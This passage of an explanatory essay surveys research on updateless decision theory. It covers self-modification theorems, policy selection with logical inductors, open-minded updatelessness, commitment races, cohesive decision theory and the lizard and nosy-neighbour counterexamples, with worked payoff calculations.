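| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best action in the other situation, judged singly, also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1.0, though it need not know what it will choose. |

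The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action. Fine-grained fairness implies that the self-modification is worth the same as some pair of actions, one here and one elsewhere, and that pair cannot be worth more than the best pair. Faith in joint argmax means that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second action to its own search. The last two assumptions imply that its later self will choose what that search would find. The agent can therefore take the best ordinary action now, leave the later choice alone, and expect to do at least as well as it would by self-modifying.

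Action coordination still excludes the agent stuck on A, because its best single action in the other situation is A, while the best pair of actions is two Bs. A stricter version in the appendix requires the agent to be certain that learning its action in one situation would never change its best action in another. This excludes any problem where two actions have to match.

The other demanding assumption is faith in joint argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must estimate the result as well as if it knew what it would do, even when it doesn't. It must also form expectations about its own expectations, which an ordinary probability distribution can do only with restrictions. A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, sums up these demands as a coherent prior,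 meaning that the agent's probabilities all fit together, and logical omniscience, meaning that it already knows the results of calculations it has not carried out.

Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax the limit on self-modification but cannot remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

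### When the earliest beliefs are arbitrary

If an agent lacks logical omniscience, its original plan may also be based on poor beliefs. A logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them consistent. Demski and colleagues describe such an agent's prior as terrible, and want later reasoning to be able to correct it, just as an updateless agent can already respond to ordinary evidence.

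A version of counterfactual mugging illustrates this. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent ten practice tosses. If all ten land tails, the chance of tails on the real toss is 11/12.

Whether the agent should use this evidence depends on how Omega decides whether to pay. If Omega pays on heads when the agent would have paid after the same ten practice tosses, the agent should update. Paying costs an average of $9.17 and brings in an average of $8.33, so the agent refuses. In general, it pays when the chance of tails is below 10/11.

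But Omega might instead base the $100 on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it could have seen. Being willing to pay after ten tails then raises the agent's reward even when the practice tosses turn out differently. For each 1 per cent of cases in which the agent is willing to pay, its expected reward rises by 50 cents. If those cases are all runs of ten tails, its expected payments rise by about 9 cents. An updateless agent therefore pays however the practice tosses land.

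Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way. It would act on a new calculation unless its choice affected branches in which the calculation came out differently. They have not proved that any procedure does this, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

They propose treating the agent's whole state of belief as the observation. This is difficult because a statement listing all of a logical inductor's current prices is much longer than any statement it has priced. They describe unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, who adds rules for these long statements so that the inductor's changes in belief become ordinary Bayesian updates. They conjecture that these rules and a few similar ones would give a more realistic theorem about self-modification.

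### Learning in place of omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to prove a similar theorem for an agent that makes mistakes and learns from them. It first shows that errors do not grow as they pass through the original proof. If the agent underestimates the result of its own search by at most 0.02, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it prefers self-modification to the best ordinary action by at most 0.02. Errors in the other steps add to this bound.

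The agent then faces the same choices repeatedly. It tests hypotheses that each recommend a pair of actions and predict a specific reward, and it stops relying on those that overestimate the reward. Under these conditions, its average shortfall from the best pair tends to zero. The average strength of its preference for modifying itself also tends to zero, given some further conditions on its beliefs about its actions and rewards. As with Appel's frequency condition, exceptions can continue forever if they become rare enough, and the theorem does not specify when they must become rare.

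One of the remaining conditions is that the agent's action in one situation is no evidence about its action in another. In the manuscript's example of why this matters, action X is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and action Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1. X is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent believes it will choose X only when its action elsewhere is the bad one, and Y only when its action elsewhere is the good one, it will value X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8.

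The manuscript offers two ways to do without this condition. In one, the agent's chosen action must be the best response to every action it might take elsewhere. The agent can check this using its own estimates. It may then have no incentive to modify itself, even though it has settled on a policy that is not the best available.

In the other, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds, and so finds the best pair in the long run. An agent that was stuck on A in the repeated two-situation problem would sometimes try B in both situations, learn that this yields 2, and come to choose it nearly always. It can explore without permanently changing itself, because it can try the actions that the change would have forced.

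Exploration of this kind can correct a bad early plan, but only if the same problem recurs and each pair of actions keeps the same average reward. It also corrects only estimates of rewards that the agent observes. If a commitment is supposed to have affected the agent's first observation, the agent has no later round in which to try a different policy and see that observation change.

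## Deciding how much to lock in, and when

An agent cannot always test its early commitments by experiment, so its designer has to decide beforehand how much of its early judgement the agent may revise in light of later discoveries. The designer could fix a complete plan at the start, or let the agent update freely and bind itself only where that helps. The differences between these designs are easiest to see when the agent discovers something its prior left out.

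### A predictor the agent had not thought of

Suppose an agent expects to play counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, gives $100 to anyone who would have paid on tails. The agent knows of only one kind of predictor, so it plans to pay, which is worth $45 on average. The coin lands tails. Before handing over the money, the agent realises that half of the predictors that offer this game are hostile. A hostile predictor also asks for $10 on tails, but on heads it takes $200 from anyone who would have paid. The agent cannot tell the two kinds apart.

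Against a hostile predictor, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−200) = −$105. With both kinds equally likely, it is worth

½ × 45 + ½ × (−105) = −$30,

while refusing is worth nothing. In general, if a share r of the predictors are hostile, paying is worth 45 − 150r dollars, so it is the better policy only when r is below 30 per cent.

| Design | Beliefs that govern the choice | Does the agent pay? |
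|---|---|---|
| Full plan at the start | The original prior | Yes |
| Policy chosen after some reasoning | Beliefs at a chosen cut-off | Yes, if the cut-off came before the discovery and the policy makes no allowance for it |
| Replanning when new possibilities come to mind | The prior it now thinks it should have had | No |
| Cohesive decision theory | Initial credences | Yes, if these are its actual first credences; no, if they are the ones it ought to have had |
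| Ordinary updating with explicit commitments | Current beliefs | Only if it has already bound itself |

UDT1.01 would also pay, because it relies on the last self that did not know how the coin had landed, and that self had not thought of hostile predictors. If the agent could recognise each kind of predictor, and each predictor based its prediction on how the agent treats its kind, the best policy would be to pay only the rewarding ones, which is worth $22.50 on average.

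### A full plan at the start

*Open-minded updatelessness* calls an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan no matter what new possibilities occur to it. The best argument for building such an agent is that nobody can gain by getting it to change its plan.

For example, a rewarding predictor might want to keep its $100. If the agent refuses to pay once it has thought of hostile predictors, the rewarding predictor can mention them every time it asks for money. The agent would then refuse to pay on tails, so the predictor owes it nothing on heads. A closed-minded agent ignores the remark, pays, and keeps its average gain of $45.

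But it also pays when half of the predictors really are hostile, and then loses an average of $30 a game for as long as it plays. Its plan may even stop making sense, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid her next planned move, and her plan doesn't include an alternative.

UDT1.1 would have refused from the start if its prior had included hostile predictors in the right proportion. A designer can allow for omissions by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "everything I have thought of is wrong". But the agent must then estimate how good or bad paying would be if the catch-all were true, without knowing what it has missed.

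### A policy chosen after some reasoning

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes that an agent run a logical inductor for a short time, f(n), before committing to a policy, and use the inductor's beliefs at that time to choose one. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's more developed beliefs at the later time n and outputs an action. The agent can keep learning after it commits, but its early beliefs determine how it acts on what it learns.

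This handles several familiar problems. If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the agent pays as long as it chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because its policy has no effect on the chance of a disaster.

It even does well in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor and could work out exactly what the predictor has done. An agent that worked this out before choosing a policy would treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes. The predictor would expect that and leave the opaque box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, it can decide to take only the opaque box and find it full.

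The difficulty is choosing f. Demski calls the method a dirty trick, because the agent must wait until its beliefs are sensible but not until it has learned the facts it would do better to ignore, and the method doesn't specify when that is. In the two-predictor example, suppose Omega uses a digit of π, and the agent thinks of hostile predictors after 100 steps of reasoning and works out after 400 steps that the digit is unfavourable.

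- If it chooses a policy at step 50, it will probably commit to paying.
- At step 200 it knows about hostile predictors but not the digit, so it can weigh both outcomes properly.
- At step 500 it already knows that paying will bring nothing, so it refuses. That is the right policy if half of the predictors are hostile, but if only 10 per cent are, it gives up an average of $30.

If the two discoveries come in the opposite order, no cut-off works, because the agent already knows the digit by the time it thinks of hostile predictors. An early policy could still have the agent use its later beliefs about predictors and ignore those about the digit, but the early self would have to realise that such a policy was worth having. Demski notes that the chosen policy may or may not be clever enough to copy better policies discovered later.

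The researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the early inductor could leave the choice of policy to a slightly later one. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, replied that adding layers gives more protection against harmful information but makes the first choice less informed. He thought the problem had no general solution, because a designer would already have to know which information the agent should use. Demski thought it might be better to follow human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much could hand control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that ignores too little would miss chances to cooperate.

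Demski also describes a problem that probably no choice of f solves. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent is crossing as a random experiment. A proof sketch, which Demski had not checked in detail, suggests that the agent eventually uses Löb's theorem to convince itself that crossing is a bad idea. With a slower f, the agent just finds the argument later.

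### Replanning when new possibilities come to mind

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, an open-minded agent revises its prior whenever it becomes aware of a new possibility. It adopts the prior it thinks it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best plan under that prior, among the plans consistent with what it has already done.

This differs from ordinary updating, because the agent still ignores how the coin landed when it evaluates its plans. In the two-predictor example, it refuses to pay because paying is worth −$30 under the enlarged prior. If only 10 per cent of the predictors were hostile, it would pay, even knowing the coin had landed tails.

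The drawback is that other agents can take advantage of it. The post illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose a driver gets 1 for daring when the other swerves and −1 for swerving when the other dares, and both get −10 if they crash. Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her response perfectly. She assumes he will swerve if he foresees that she would dare, so she plans to dare whatever he does.

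He dares anyway. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors are "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever she would do. If she gives this type a probability of c, a policy of daring is worth (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c, and a policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. She therefore swerves if c is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. But a normal predictor can foresee this too, and he dares because it will make her think of crazy predictors. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have won 1.

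An agent could avoid this by replanning only when nobody could exploit the change. But in Chicken, that agent would keep daring even if it thought most predictors were crazy. *Open-minded updatelessness* recommends replanning even when others could exploit the change, because this maximises expected utility under the prior the agent now endorses.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this could restart a commitment race, a problem he had described in an earlier post. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins if the other driver notices in time, so both have a reason to commit before thinking it through. Kokotajlo pointed out that open-minded agents could also race to do surprising things to change each other's priors. A threat would itself make an open-minded agent aware of a type of opponent it is better to give in to.

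The reply was that an agent aware of such opponents from the start would also have given in. Others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider anyway. This is a good answer to the charge that open-mindedness is irrational, but opponents still have an incentive to make threats.

The agent also needs a way to set its revised prior. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. In the example, heads and tails remain equally likely, but the rule doesn't specify what share of predictors is hostile, and the decision depends on whether that share exceeds 30 per cent. Some philosophers reject even keeping the ratios, because discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

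### Which initial beliefs should count

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reaches a similar theory from a philosophical debate about agents who cannot commit themselves. In one case from that debate, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

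If Eve could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get 0.999. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that her decision theory is sound and that she only lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham is unconvinced, because they excuse a rule's bad result in one situation by pointing out that the agent would have done well in another. Other rules avoid the disaster even when the agent cannot bind herself.

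One such rule is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It ranks complete strategies by

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · u(w), summed over all possible worlds w,

where ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in w if it follows strategy s, and u(w) is the utility of that world. The formula has causal and evidential versions, which interpret "if it follows strategy s" differently. The agent needs no willpower and need not have made a plan beforehand, and its strategy, like a policy, can allow for what it learns.

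The theory's answer in the two-predictor example depends on what counts as an initial credence, and Meacham considers several possibilities. If ic is the agent's actual first beliefs, it gives no probability to hostile predictors. Judged by those beliefs, the later discovery is a mistake, so the agent should still pay. Meacham finds this reading uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to give an agent's first beliefs such authority. On a more attractive reading, ic is the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. If an agent with those credences would expect half of the predictors to be hostile, it refuses to pay, as an open-minded agent does.

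In another version of the theory, the agent averages over what it now thinks its initial credences might have been. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that it began by ruling out hostile predictors, and 40 per cent sure that it began by giving them a probability of one half. Paying is then worth 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × (−30) = $15, so the agent pays. It would refuse if it were less than 40 per cent sure that it began by ruling them out. It is odd for the decision to depend on this, because the agent's initial credences have no bearing on how many hostile predictors there are.

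A common objection to cohesive decision theory is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs. Meacham replies that this begs the question, since an agent that accepts the theory currently believes it is reasonable to follow the strategy that is best by its initial credences. He admits that the theory has some awkward results. For example, under the theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar even though she believes she will probably start drinking there, presumably because the best complete strategy is to go and stay sober.

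### Updating, with commitments where they pay

A designer can also keep ordinary updating and give the agent ways to bind itself. In the example, an updating agent without a commitment would refuse to pay, because it knows the coin has landed tails. If it had signed a contract before the toss, with a penalty of more than $10 for not paying, it would pay but regret having signed.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues for this approach. Bayesians can usually tolerate a poor prior, because reasonable priors tend to converge as evidence comes in. An agent that judges every later choice by its prior loses this protection, so even its own early mistakes in mathematics can keep distorting its choices.

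The post also discusses how far back an agent should look for the commitments it would have made. Updateless decision theorists at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University disagreed about this. One view is that the agent should go back to before it existed, in case someone examined its code when deciding whether to create it. But at that point it would know nothing about the universe beyond what it could work out by pure reason. If it instead goes back only to some time after its creation, when it knew the basic facts, it is less clear why it could not have just made its commitments then. The post suggests that a new agent has too little computing power to think through every possible commitment at once.

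The proposed alternative is "Son of EDT", which is whatever an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) turns itself into when it chooses commitments. Unlike a UDT agent, it chooses them using everything it has learned so far. However, an agent free to modify itself may start doing so as soon as it is switched on, when it knows almost nothing. A designer could withhold that power until the agent knows more, but would have to decide when to grant it, which is much like choosing f in policy selection.

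The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is also sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself. On his account, someone who had bound herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem would not be making a decision when she took it. She would "blindly execute the plan", and her only rational choice would have come earlier, when she decided whether to bind herself.

Schmied's position in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* is based on a similar distinction. People who find updateless recommendations absurd may still agree that committing in advance is sometimes useful. Schmied suggests that they make one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Commitment theory would be the separate subject of working out what this covers, and it would not require anyone to call the resulting acts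 rational.

Schmied tests this on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the deadly bomb in the left box because it expected you to see it and take the right box. If it had expected you to take the left box anyway, it would have kept that box empty.

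A policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. If avoiding the hours of cleaning is worth $100 to you, that policy is better when judged beforehand, unless you count such a death as worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. An updateless agent therefore takes the left box even when it can see the bomb. Schmied describes this as keeping faith with your past self, which is easier to accept than the claim that burning to death is the rational choice.

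The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the proposal, argued that which act is rational is a separate question from which procedure for choosing acts is rational, and that the best procedure need not produce the rational act. He compared this to the difference between judging individual acts by their consequences and judging general rules by theirs. A designer has to choose a procedure, so the disagreement about acts matters less here.

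Commitment theory still has to specify whose beliefs decide what would have been good. One reader noted that if you make the great commitment now, your present decision theory gives you a reason to bind yourself only with regard to things you learn later. So someone who already knows about hostile predictors will commit to refusing them, while someone who hasn't yet thought of them will commit to paying, unless the commitment also lets them correct the beliefs behind it.

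### What Soto and Yudkowsky disagree about

In February 2024, Soto described a general difficulty with letting an agent's action depend on a piece of information. The agent can respond better to the world, but it may lose the benefit of cooperating with its counterfactual selves or of standing firm against a rival. Only a completely updateless agent never has a use for commitments, and Soto thinks complete updatelessness is a bad way to decide because the agent relies entirely on beliefs it formed before it knew much. He also rejects the suggestion that the agent could learn everything first and then choose what to use, because if that choice depends on everything it has learned, the agent has already lost the advantage of not reacting.

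Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. It might prefer ignorance if someone punished it specifically for knowing something, but Yudkowsky thinks such punishment would be perverse and would also leave the punisher worse off.

Soto accepted that an updateless agent can learn and that its plan can specify how to use what it learns. He also agreed that updatelessness is what an agent needs if it only wants to maximise expected utility under its prior. But he argued that the prior has to determine in advance which information may affect which actions, and that this will differ between priors. He knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would end up with priors that let them coordinate.

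The two-predictor example shows how little of this is a dispute about logic. The early self could add a clause to its plan: "Refuse if you later discover that many predictors are hostile." With this clause, an updateless agent can use the discovery, as Yudkowsky says. But a rewarding predictor might also plant the idea to avoid paying out $100. Let g be the probability that such a discovery is genuine, in which case half the predictors are hostile, and suppose that otherwise a rewarding predictor has made it up. In the situations the clause covers, a policy of paying anyway is worth

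−30g + 45(1 − g) = 45 − 75g.

The clause is worth including if g is above 60 per cent. An early self with a good estimate of g will write a good plan. An early self that has never thought about hostile predictors or misleading remarks has little to base an estimate on, but its estimate will still bind its later self. Yudkowsky is more confident than Soto that the priors of advanced agents will be good enough.

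They also disagree about how strong the pressure to commit early will be. With the Chicken payoffs used above, suppose each driver can commit to daring now or wait and let the other commit first. Committing is better if the chance that the opponent won't yield is below 2/11. If both drivers put this chance at 10 per cent, each expects −0.1 from committing and −1 from waiting, so both commit and crash, and each gets −10. Neither has miscalculated. Either might have revised the 10 per cent after thinking for longer, but each was afraid that the other would commit first.

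One of Soto's readers argued that well-designed agents would not race in this way, because they would make bullying unprofitable. If a bully has committed to daring, an agent that dares back with probability p leaves it with an average payoff of 1 − 11p. When p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, that is less than the zero each would get if both swerved. A bully that foresees this gains nothing by committing. However, if the bully has already committed and will not change course, daring back at this rate lowers the agent's own average from −1 to about −1.8. Soto agreed that such strategies could help in practice, but said that whether they work again depends on what each agent believes about the other. A rival might, for instance, punish any idea of fairness that differs too much from its own.

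Another reader wanted agents to use the results of their own reasoning but stay updateless about what they observe. Under this compromise, if the agent in the two-predictor example discovers the hostile predictors by thinking, it refuses for the right reason, because it takes the discovery into account and ignores the coin. Thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by its own standards. The drawback is that the agent refuses whenever Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π that the agent can calculate. Soto doubted that everyone would draw the line between reasoning and observation in the same place, or that rivals would pass up the chance to exploit an agent that reacts to its own reasoning.

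It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Soto compares a firm early commitment to a large bet on one's prior, which has good results if the prior is right but may be ruinous if it is wrong. Agents that keep updating avoid the worst conflicts but may lose much of what they have to agents that don't.

### How odd possibilities can outweigh evidence

Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a very broad prior creates a new problem, though it would seem to solve the problem of missing possibilities. Such a prior includes worlds whose inhabitants reward the agent for what it does in other worlds. In Demski's example, lizards reward agents who refuse counterfactual muggings in every other world. If the lizard world has a probability of one in a million and the reward is worth $100 million, it adds $100 to the expected value of refusing, which outweighs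 the expected gain of $45 from paying Omega. An updateless agent would still refuse after seeing that it does not live among lizards.

Wei Dai questioned whether the problem is specific to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might never eat apples because its prior includes a god who rewards this after death. Dai thought both kinds of agent need a reasonable prior, and that working out what counts as reasonable is a philosophical problem. Demski replied that UDT has this problem too, but that the lizards are an additional, harder one. Another reader pointed out that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel out the lizards. Demski conceded that the original claim was too strong, but still expected remote possibilities to influence many of an updateless agent's choices more than the facts around it do.

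The same thing can happen when an agent is unsure about its own values. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a world where only rainbows have value and a 50% chance that it is in one where only puppies do, and it will find out which before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. An updateless agent plans to make whichever turns out to be valuable, for an average of 95. Making rainbows in either case would average only 50.

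Now suppose each hypothesis about what matters also assigns value to what happens in the other world. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbours". If rainbows are what matters, rainbows in both worlds are worth 200, so always making rainbows averages 100. Responding to the evidence still averages 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning it is in the puppy world.

Some early commitments also become harder to accept with repetition. Demski describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns the next week and asks for money again over the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so the second payment looks as good as the first. At $10 a week for 50 years, the agent pays $26,000 over a toss whose result it has known all along. Some readers accepted this, since the agent would have received $260,000 on heads. Demski suggests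 treating the prior as the outcome of bargaining between the agent's possible selves, who might agree to one such trade without agreeing to repeat it indefinitely. He later accepted that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition.

Demski proposes a condition called learning-UDT as an alternative to a prior that binds the agent forever. For each thing the agent learns, there must come a time after which all its choices agree with those of an updateless agent that had that knowledge from the start. The agent may honour its earlier judgement for a while, but not indefinitely. This is stricter than Appel's frequency condition, which allows rare deferrals to continue forever. Learning-UDT restricts the prior, since an agent that meets the condition still acts on its original prior. A prior with enough weight on lizards or nosy neighbours would fail it.
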